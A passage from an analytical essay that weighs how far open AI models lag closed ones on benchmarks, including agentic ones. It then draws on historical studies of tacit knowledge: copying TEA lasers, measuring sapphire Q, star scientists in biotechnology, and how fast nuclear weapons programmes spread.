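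The public tests also have problems. Developers reported many of the older scores, and all the scores that mark when open models caught up on one public test, Humanity's Last Exam. Only six of the 17 tests had a single independent evaluator running every model in a comparable way. Where a major model had no score on a test, Ihle and co-authors had the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether the missing result would have changed the lag much, and they overruled it in some cases. They still found that the lag had grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests, which is some reason to believe the trend.

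Open models do well on some private tests. A July 2026 blog post from the company Gradient reports that the open model Kimi K3 came third on the Vals Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The index uses private tasks in finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding, and runs every model on a given test in the same harness. The ranking doesn't show how many months Kimi K3 is behind the leaders, but its third place is evidence against the idea that private tests always expose a large gap.

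WeirdML, Ihle's own private test, is the clearest case of a long lag on tasks that require little agency. Models get five attempts at each of its unusual machine-learning problems and, according to Epoch AI, have no external tools. In mid-2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that open models still hadn't matched OpenAI's o1-preview on WeirdML after 11 months. On METR's much more agentic tasks, DeepSeek's R1 had already passed o1-preview within about four months. Both tests are private, so secrecy can't explain the difference, and if agency explained it, the lag would be longer on METR's tasks.

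### Why score gaps can mislead

Even without contamination, the gap between two scores can make followers look especially weak at agentic work. This can happen for three reasons.

CAISI's three mathematics tests were too easy to show much of a gap in percentage points, since GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored at least 96% on each. Log-odds don't fix this, because near 100% a small difference in score produces a large difference in log-odds. On SMT 2025, scores of 99% and 96% give a log-odds gap of 1.42, almost as large as the one on PortBench, although three percentage points amount to fewer than two of the test's 58 problems. On OTIS-AIME 2025, the log-odds gap is infinite because GPT-5.5 solved every problem. The table of log-odds therefore leaves out mathematics.

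Agentic tests can reach a ceiling too. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR has so few tasks that are hard enough. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

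Small weaknesses also compound over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%, and a single mistake ruins the task. Over 32 steps, the number in AISI's network, the first model succeeds 52% of the time (0.98³²) and the second 19% (0.95³²). The gap grows from 3 percentage points on a single step to 33 on the whole task, though neither model becomes less accurate per step. The gap also grows in log-odds, from 0.95 to 1.52, so compounding could account for much of the difference between the agentic and narrow gaps in CAISI's results.

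METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, which is consistent with errors compounding over a task. But agents don't fail purely by chance. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If random slips caused all the failures, GPT-5 should have failed on most of these tasks some of the time. A model that always fails at a task probably lacks something the task needs, which could be an agentic ability or just a piece of knowledge.

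The third reason is fast progress, which turns the same delay into a larger gap in task length. METR (2026) found that the leading time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a follower eight months behind can do tasks less than half as long as the leader's, since 2^(8/7) = 2.2. If the doubling time is now 4.3 months, the same delay means a 3.6-fold gap, so when the leader reaches 16 hours, the follower is at about four and a half. The current rate is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If these estimates were exact, progress would be much faster still. On a test where scores are near the maximum, an eight-month delay might mean a gap of only a point or two.

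### Why lags in months are more reliable

None of these distortions should make a lag in months longer on one kind of test than on the other. Suppose that a single ability determines the scores on every test, and that more ability always means a higher score. If a follower is now as able as the leader was five months ago, it will get the leader's scores from five months ago on every test, however long or easy the test is. In symbols, let d be the lag, θ_L the leader's ability, θ_F the follower's, and f the rule that turns ability into a score on some test. Then

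θ_F(t) = θ_L(t − d) implies f(θ_F(t)) = f(θ_L(t − d))

for every f, so d is the same on every test.

Suppose the leader in the compounding example got 95% of steps right in January and gets 98% right in June, when the follower reaches 95%. The follower is then three points behind on single steps and 33 points behind on the 32-step task. But it has matched the leader's January score on both, so the lag is five months on both.

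*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that test scores can roughly show which of two models is better, but that the size of the difference depends on the scale someone chooses. A lag can still be measured, because it needs only the order of the scores and the dates. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by ErnestScribbler (2026), METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR has misjudged how long people take on its tasks. That error wouldn't change which older model a follower has matched, as long as it affects all models equally.

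Noise can still distort lags, most of all near a test's ceiling, where a tiny difference in score can correspond to months of progress. The range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 covers more than 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Compounding alone can't explain why AISI found longer lags on the network than on the short problems. If noise and the wide spacing of releases don't explain the difference, then either more than one ability is involved or something affected the leaders' and followers' scores differently.

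The tests plausibly measure more than one ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that anyone using a one-ability model like CAISI's needs to check carefully that a single ability drives the answers. Researchers at Ai2, an American AI institute, found that this assumption can fail even within one test. In a test of responses to harmful requests, the harmful prompts mostly measured safety, while the harmless ones mixed in were more closely related to general reasoning. R1's results on WeirdML and METR's tasks also suggest several abilities, but followers are not necessarily slowest to catch up on the agentic ones.

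### Harness, token budget and hosting

How an evaluator runs a test can affect leaders and followers differently, and this does change the measured lags. CAISI runs all models in the same simple harness, a loop in which the model thinks, uses a tool and reads the result. METR chooses a harness for each model after some trial runs. A common harness makes the comparison cleaner but can disadvantage a model trained to work in a different one. CAISI thinks its harness, instructions and token limits probably explain why its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

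Instructions affect scores even on short questions. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that adds a few lines of formatting instructions, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 was less than two percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on each test with the prompt, but might have looked clearly worse at mathematics without it. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench also varied, from 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment to 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month.

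An agent can also fail because it runs out of tokens. CAISI allows a million tokens for each task on PortBench and CTF-Archive and half a million on SWE-bench Verified, counting most of the text a model reads at a reduced rate. A model that needs more steps to reach the same result will hit these limits sooner. Token limits don't seem to explain the short lags on AISI's security problems, though. When AISI repeated that comparison with 96 problems instead of 70 and a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the followers still matched the same closed models.

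Leading developers usually run their own closed models, but testers have to find somewhere to run an open one. CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, and used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their security tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so its overall security score is based only on ExploitBench.

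CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond and, for GLM-5.2, on a mathematics test. These checks would catch a serious fault, but a slight one might show only on long tasks. If a hosting problem lowered a follower's reliability from 98% to 97% per step, the drop would be hard to notice on an exam, but the chance of completing 32 steps would fall from 52% to 38%. The follower would then match an older leader on the long task than on the exam, so the hosting problem would lengthen its measured agentic lag.

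## What studies of science found about tacit knowledge

Premise 2 was that tacit knowledge spreads slowly. Sociologists tested this by following physicists as they tried to copy each other's equipment, and economists tested it by looking at where new biotechnology firms appeared.

Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. The remark leaves open whether people could never put such knowledge into words or just haven't managed to so far. If they could, a rival may need only a good manual to acquire the skill.

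### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. People could write down relational tacit knowledge, though perhaps only a bit at a time. It may go unstated because an expert is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear.

Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Cyclists can't describe how they balance, but Collins thinks someone could in principle describe it.

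Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A blog post, Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes Collins's example of riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires knowing conventions that nobody states. Language is similar, because its speakers keep changing it together. Collins doesn't foresee anyone being able to write this kind of knowledge down, although some future genius might prove him wrong. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects the category and argues that a social account of how people understand and interpret each other can explain the same things.

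Real skills usually mix all three kinds of tacit knowledge. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. The three kinds also feel the same to a learner, because each requires contact with someone who has the knowledge.

Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge includes secrets. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, finds the line between tacit and explicit knowledge ambiguous in such cases. It is still better to treat secrets separately from other tacit knowledge when predicting how fast a skill will spread.

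### Copying a laser

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. At higher pressures, an electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to form. It had a laser working at atmospheric pressure in early 1968 and a more sophisticated version that autumn, but both remained military secrets for two years. The device became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric".

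*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the laser, Collins asked each laboratory he found for the names of others, and located seven in Britain that had built one or were trying to. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched research grant applications and papers citing the original work. These checks found no other laboratories, and the citation search found only one of the seven. Collins interviewed people at all seven and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. It was easy to tell which laboratories had acquired the skill, because their lasers worked.

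The project was small by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins found nobody who had succeeded, even counting those who used unpublished reports. Laboratories learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone going to work elsewhere for a while. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn by talking to a person who had all the particulars but had never built a laser, and both failed.

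Rivalry was part of the problem. Scientists let visitors in but often answered only the questions the visitors asked, knowing they would not think to ask about some important things. Even after Collins told the British universities about each other's work, they didn't get in touch with one another.

But complete openness would not have solved the problem, because the builders didn't fully understand their own lasers. One builder had four theories of how the device worked, and they all contradicted each other. Whether one laser worked depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of previous experience.

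In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a similar mistake. Someone building the laser from its circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, making its inductance too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laser would instead build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram showed the connections correctly, but it didn't show that the length of the lead mattered.

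Builders could also worry too much about a detail. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory Collins studied found such electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why the copy failed, and gave up.

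The study supports premise 2, but only up to a point. Collins says the field was probably unusually good for showing tacit knowledge, because it was new and experimental. Papers were an unreliable guide to building the device, but the delays were not very long. A British defence laboratory and a French one built the more sophisticated version at most six months after the Canadians, which Collins mentions as a sign that a laboratory could reinvent the device without reading about it.

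### Measuring sapphire

A much longer delay occurred with a measurement of sapphire. Physicists planning new detectors of gravitational waves needed mirrors made of a material that goes on vibrating for a long time after it is set ringing. They describe this property by a number called the quality factor, or Q. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the size of its vibrations after *t* seconds is

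A(t) = A₀ e^(−πft/Q)

where A₀ is the size at the start. The vibrations halve after Q ln 2 / (πf) seconds. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. At the roughly 40,000 vibrations a second of the small crystals used in such tests, that means halving in about 37 minutes. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, which means halving in under five minutes.

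In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) interviewed members of a group at Glasgow University and watched some of their experiments to study how they finally measured a high Q in sapphire. In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of the group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards, a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group tried 20 different ways of suspending it over three weeks, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. The piece turned out to be worse than Checkhov had thought.

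Checkhov came back in 1999 with another piece and spent some 90 hours in the laboratory in a single week. In mid-June, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million, and it got a similar result with American sapphire. A group member later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian present. The skill had taken a year to pass from Moscow to Glasgow, including only about three weeks of working side by side.

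The measurement involves hanging a crystal in a loop of thread in a vacuum, setting it ringing and timing how fast the vibrations fade. Anything that drains energy from the crystal lowers the result. Working with Checkhov, the group learned several things:

- Very short threads made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Russians had published a diagram with a short thread, but readers could easily have taken it as schematic.
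- Fine Chinese silk worked better than the steel piano wire that Glasgow had been using.
- A poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs. Glasgow had been pumping for about two and a half hours before each run, and Checkhov's way halved that.
- The thread needed just the right amount of grease. With too much, the crystal wobbled, and with too little, the thread stuck and slipped. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread behind his ear to grease it, which worked for only some of the Glasgow physicists.
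- After several runs with the same low result, the right response was to go on making tiny changes, if necessary for days. Glasgow would have accepted the result after a morning.

The Russians had already written in their book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. But no written instruction conveyed how much fat to use or how much care to take with it.

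A simple calculation shows why the group could not easily have worked out for itself which details mattered. Energy losses add up, so

1/Q_measured = 1/Q_crystal + 1/Q_clamp + 1/Q_thread

where the last two terms are the losses at the clamp holding the thread and in the thread itself. Suppose the crystal's own Q is 400 million, but a bad clamp alone would limit the measurement to 50 million and a badly greased thread alone would limit it to 200 million. Together they give about 36 million. If the group now greases the thread perfectly, the result rises only to 44 million, and the grease looks unimportant. With a perfect clamp, the same change would have raised the result from 133 million to 400 million. The largest loss hides the effect of everything else, so a group that tests one detail at a time can discard the right answer.

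Contact also gave the Glasgow group the confidence to persist. After a few days in Moscow, they believed the Russian results, although they hadn't seen a high Q there, and they kept believing them through months of failure. A physicist similarly told Collins that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe in it without knowing it could work.

Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge. Contacts between Russian and Western scientists were weak during and after the Cold War, and some Western physicists doubted the results or suspected that the Russians had special crystals. There were also other ways to succeed. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire. The case is therefore good evidence that contact speeds up replication, but weak evidence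 about how long a determined group would need without it.

### Biotechnology firms and star scientists

These two studies each cover about a dozen laboratories at most. *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, by Zucker, Darby and Brewer, looks for the same pattern in a whole industry by examining where and when American biotechnology firms started between 1976 and 1989. If anyone could learn the new genetic techniques from journals, firms would have had little reason to start near the scientists who developed them.

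The research team picked out 327 leading scientists, or "stars", from all over the world. According to NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, a star was someone who by 1990 had reported more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting them. The economists then used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counting events. In general form, it looks like this:

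ln(expected number of new firms) = a + b × stars + c × universities + d × venture capital firms + …

Zucker and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They found that the timing and location of new firms depended mainly on measures of scientific talent, particularly the number of star scientists nearby. Good universities attracted stars, but the stars also had an independent effect. After controlling for talent, areas with more venture capital firms were less likely to see new firms start, which suggests that people with the knowledge were scarcer than money.

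A related study, *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, comes closer to explaining how the knowledge spread. Star scientists were especially protective of their ideas in the early years and tended to work with colleagues at their own institutions, which slowed the spread of the techniques. Firms needed their own scientists to work with stars at the laboratory bench. The stars' knowledge remained extraordinarily valuable for about 10 to 15 years after the founding discovery in 1973.

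Those 10 to 15 years roughly indicate how long scarce knowledge can give its holders an advantage, but not all of that knowledge was tacit. The study attributes the stars' value to both scarce techniques and a genius for applying them, and genius doesn't spread at all. Stars also had secrets, and a famous name may have helped a firm in other ways. The regression can't separate these reasons why firms started where the stars were.

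### Tacit or merely unwritten

Some economists doubt that tacit knowledge deserves so much attention. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that much of what people call tacit is knowledge that nobody has written down because it hasn't been worth the cost. For them, the useful question is who would pay to write it down and who would benefit.

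Suppose that a full manual for a laser would take its inventor three months to write and would save every other laboratory six months. Even if only one laboratory used the manual, it would save more time than it took to write. But the inventor would do all the work, save no time and perhaps help a rival. So the inventor doesn't write it, and an outsider might conclude that the skill can't be put into words.

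The laser study gives some support to this. One of the inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted the development programme for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. When teaching in person takes that much time, writing things down becomes more attractive. A much more detailed article later appeared, with scale drawings and lists of part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first phoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material. At the time of writing, Collins did not know whether the laboratory would succeed.

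Steinmueller points out in *Economics of knowledge codification* that the technologies for recording knowledge improve, so people can eventually record knowledge that was once tacit. A video of Checkhov greasing a thread would have conveyed more than the words "pork fat".

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?*, reply that the sceptics fail to distinguish knowing facts from knowing how to do something. They also deny that writing knowledge down is always progress, and argue that people rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing something. The sapphire case supports this last point, since the Russians had described the clamp and the grease in print and the descriptions weren't enough.

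In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins answers part of Cowan and colleagues' case, though he does not address them. He concedes that relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, could in principle be made explicit, and that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. But he insists that knowledge "is still tacit when it is tacit", whatever may happen to it later. Until someone writes it down, a learner has to get it from a person who has it.

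Both sides can be right about how fast a skill spreads. The Glasgow physicists needed Checkhov in 1999 even if a better book could have replaced him. But if cost is the main obstacle, the delay should shrink when enough people want the skill and someone has a reason to pay for spreading it. A delay measured in a small, poorly funded field shouldn't be assumed to hold everywhere.

### When tacit knowledge stops holding others back

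Collins describes several ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. Scientists who work together notice what they had failed to mention, and they pick up habits from each other that nobody has yet explained. Better theory explains why certain habits work. Eventually, someone may build a device that carries out the whole procedure and takes little skill to use.

Packaging can have the largest effect, because the buyer of a device doesn't need to know how to build it. Two Canadian firms bought rights to the TEA laser and began manufacturing it, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own. The firms still needed drawings and continuing advice from the inventors. Building the laser was still hard, but only a few manufacturers now had to learn how.

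Standard parts also help because a builder can get a property right without knowing that it matters. A builder who orders the same transformer as the inventor, for example, gets the right inductance. With improvised parts, each laboratory has to rediscover which properties are important. The part numbers in the later laser article may therefore have helped builders more than another page of theory would have.

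Each group that learns a skill can also teach it. If every skilled group trains one more each year, one group becomes 32 after five years. Rivalry can stop this, as it did among the British universities. Having more trained people helps a skill spread only if they are willing to talk, or if competitors can hire them.

Finally, a learner can manage without a teacher if experiments are quick and cheap enough. Suppose a device works only when six details are all right, and each has one right and one wrong setting. Trying the 64 combinations in random order takes about 32 attempts on average, which is a month at one attempt per day or half an hour at one per minute. If the learner can test each detail separately, six tests are enough. The sapphire physicists could not test quickly or separately, because each run took hours and one bad detail could hide the others.

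Feedback also has to be clear. Everyone could agree on whether a laser worked. But when scientists disagree about what a correct result would look like, a failed replication may mean either that the original claim is wrong or that the replication was done badly. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress, and more experiments don't necessarily resolve it.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons, where tests are expensive and conspicuous. For AI agents, the studies of lasers, sapphire and biotechnology suggest five conditions to check:

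- whether followers can buy or download tools that contain the leaders' know-how, such as harnesses and training environments
- whether developers use similar enough chips, software and models for one developer's method to work for another
- how many engineers have successfully trained agents, and how freely they talk or change employers
- how long a training experiment takes, what it costs, and whether a failure points to its cause
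- whether followers know that the goal is achievable, which they do as soon as a leading developer demonstrates it in public

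## What the history of nuclear weapons shows

Nuclear weapons are the case people cite most often for premise 2, the claim that tacit knowledge spreads slowly. The main source is a 1995 study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They asked whether written knowledge is enough to build an atomic bomb. If it is, a state with the right documents and enough fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs) should be able to build one without much trouble. If it isn't, each new programme should have to redo much of the first one's work, and a programme that tries to copy an existing bomb should struggle to reproduce it.

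They looked for evidence in interviews with weapons designers, the record of other countries, and the wartime history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs.

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, the relevant physics was already well understood. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought building a bomb would be easy once there was enough fissile material. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated, according to a summary two sociologists wrote for The Independent.

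Written physics was not enough to build the bomb, but the missing knowledge wasn't necessarily tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that Los Alamos might have needed only more written knowledge of metallurgy and engineering, though they doubt it. Los Alamos was also inventing the bomb, whereas premise 2 is about how quickly others can follow.

### What designers meant by judgement

By the late 1980s, American weapons designers had the fastest computers in the world and simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, so written knowledge should have been more likely to replace experience in their field than in any other.

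MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories about unclassified aspects of their work. The designers regarded their computer programs as approximations, and one said that the programs explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers adjusted the programs to fit the results of past nuclear tests, and they thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured power of the explosion came within 25% of it. Even a correct prediction was weak evidence that the model behind it was right, because a test mostly gave a total for everything that had happened in a very short time, and several different models could produce the same total.

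Designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. They thought a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Newcomers learned by working alongside senior designers, who reviewed their proposals. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test.

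Manufacturing depended on judgement too. The documents were never exact enough to guarantee that a factory could make the same thing twice, so production workers learned to work out what the documents left unclear. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the factory asked the designers whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, were answering 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

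One interviewee tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". This is some evidence against Cowan, David and Foray's view that much tacit knowledge is just knowledge that hasn't been worth the cost of writing down, because a weapons laboratory could easily afford a textbook and had good reason to want one. Still, this was only one person's attempt.

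The interviewees also had a motive for stressing judgement. The laboratories were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing, and their case was stronger if computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists never claimed their programs were sufficient. I find the other limitation that MacKenzie and Spinardi mention more serious.

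Nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, in which a small change could cause a failure. Simpler bombs tolerate more error, so a state building its first one may need less judgement.

### How long later programmes took

The record of other countries is better evidence of how fast the skill spreads. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi. South Africa's end date is the date of its first weapon, not of a test.

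| Country | Start | First test | Years of work | Years after the first American test | Had a written design to copy | Had staff from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | – | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 7 | Yes, partly from memory | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 15 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | 19 | No | No |
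| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | 29 | Not known | Not known |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | 34 | Not known | Not known |

Every later programme took longer than the first, even though knowing that a bomb was possible helped the later ones a lot. The Soviet research effort was modest until the American bombs of 1945 showed that such a weapon was feasible. The Soviet Union then made building one a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. An official American history published in 1945 also revealed which broad approaches had worked, so later programmes could pursue fewer of them at once.

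The Soviet Union had much more than this. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. The bomb they built differed only slightly from the original.

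Britain had people as well as documents. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped compile a manual from memory. They hoped the manual would spare them most of the work. But none of them had seen every part of the project, and they could know what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. An early plan for British atomic research, covering reactors as well as weapons, called for a staff of under 400. By 1952 there were more than 5,000, over 1,000 of whom worked on weapons. The team wanted to stay close to a design that had worked, but it changed the design twice, the first time because of worries about safety in flight.

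Both cases fit the prediction that copying is hard, but the difference between them fits premise 2 less well. If the main obstacle had been knowledge that passes only through personal contact, Britain should have finished faster than the Soviet Union, whose only contact with anyone from Los Alamos was through Fuchs's documents. Instead, Britain took a year longer. It had fewer resources for making fissile material, and other parts of the British government resisted releasing skilled staff, while Stalin gave the Soviet programme very high priority.

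Livermore is a cleaner case because it had neither of Britain's problems. It opened in September 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written and to the American stock of fissile material. But few of its staff had designed a weapon, and relations with Los Alamos were too tense for easy collaboration. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the test tower standing. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. However, Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures may reflect the risks of novelty more than a lack of tacit knowledge. The foreign programmes known by 1995 all seem to have succeeded in their first test.

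Pakistan may be another case in which the main obstacle was neither secrecy nor material. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, but Pakistan still needed several years to master part of the design. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds that China reportedly supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. This evidence is weak because it comes from news reports and officials' remarks about a secret programme.

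With the hydrogen bomb, most later countries moved faster than the United States. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first step than for later ones, which suggests that organisations need less help with a hard task once they have done another.

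### Could anyone uninvent the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi used these findings to challenge the common view that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. Skills that people pass on in person can die with them, even if the documents survive. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, they argue, a state that wanted the bomb could not rely on the surviving papers and objects alone and would in a sense have to invent it again.

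They qualify this heavily. People would still know that a bomb is possible. Engineers could learn many of the relevant skills in civil nuclear power or other military work, and there might be a simpler route to a crude weapon that no programme has needed to take. The need for tacit knowledge would therefore act like friction, slowing rearmament, perhaps enough for other countries to notice in time.

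Something similar happened on a small scale when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Designers became more confident in their computer programs, especially as some senior staff left. After testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal. During the pause they still had all their documents and most of their people, but without tests they had lost a way of finding out that they were wrong.

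Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument from skills to the whole system that sustains them. A weapons complex needs money, recruits, working organisations and political support, and it starts to break down if these dwindle. But Ritchie also thinks that a disarmed state would probably succeed in rebuilding its weapons if it made this a national priority regardless of time, difficulty and cost. On that view, losing the skills makes building the bomb expensive again, but not impossible.

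### Three beginners and twenty countries

The best-known evidence on the other side is an experiment at Livermore. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that in 1964, American officials were wondering how many more countries would get the bomb. The laboratory hired people with no background in weapons to find out whether they could design a bomb. They had computer support but could use only public information, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*.

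The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names three participants, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden. All had recently finished physics doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967 and, according to the National Security Archive, concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The article on Kris Yotam's wiki reports that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the final report, told Dobson and Selden that their design was comparable to the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

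The effort took about as long as the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, with a tiny fraction of the people. The report drew wide attention when the government declassified it in 2003, because it implied that essentially no design secrets were left by the 1960s. This is a problem for anyone who relies on secrecy, but less so for MacKenzie and Spinardi, who themselves mention students drafting roughly feasible designs from public documents. Their argument is mainly about turning a design into a working object, and the three physicists only had to produce a design. The physicists also had an expert to judge their design, whereas a real newcomer would have had to test it to find out whether it worked.

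In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, examines the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, in twenty countries. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. Making fissile material is usually the largest part of a weapons programme, so if countries can do it alone, controls on technology lose much of their force. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, formerly secret American and British government studies support Kemp's conclusion.

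Kemp's explanation is that the technology has not changed while states have become more capable. A country that could not have built such a machine in 1960 may have had plenty of good engineers by 1990, even if none of them had ever seen one. Tacit knowledge can still be important, since general engineering experience is largely tacit too, but a follower can acquire the skill outside the leader's laboratory. Dennis gives a similar example from biology. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

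In remarks quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp argues that governments should put more effort into persuading states not to want the bomb, because international security ultimately depends on "the difficult business of politics". Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls on technology, though.

### Badly run programmes

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that recent nuclear weapons programmes had been slower than early ones. If Kemp is right that the bomb has become easier to build, they should have been faster. Hymans counted 17 states that had made a dedicated effort to get nuclear weapons. The seven that started before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and they took about 17 years on average. Iran's effort was still unresolved after a quarter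 of a century.

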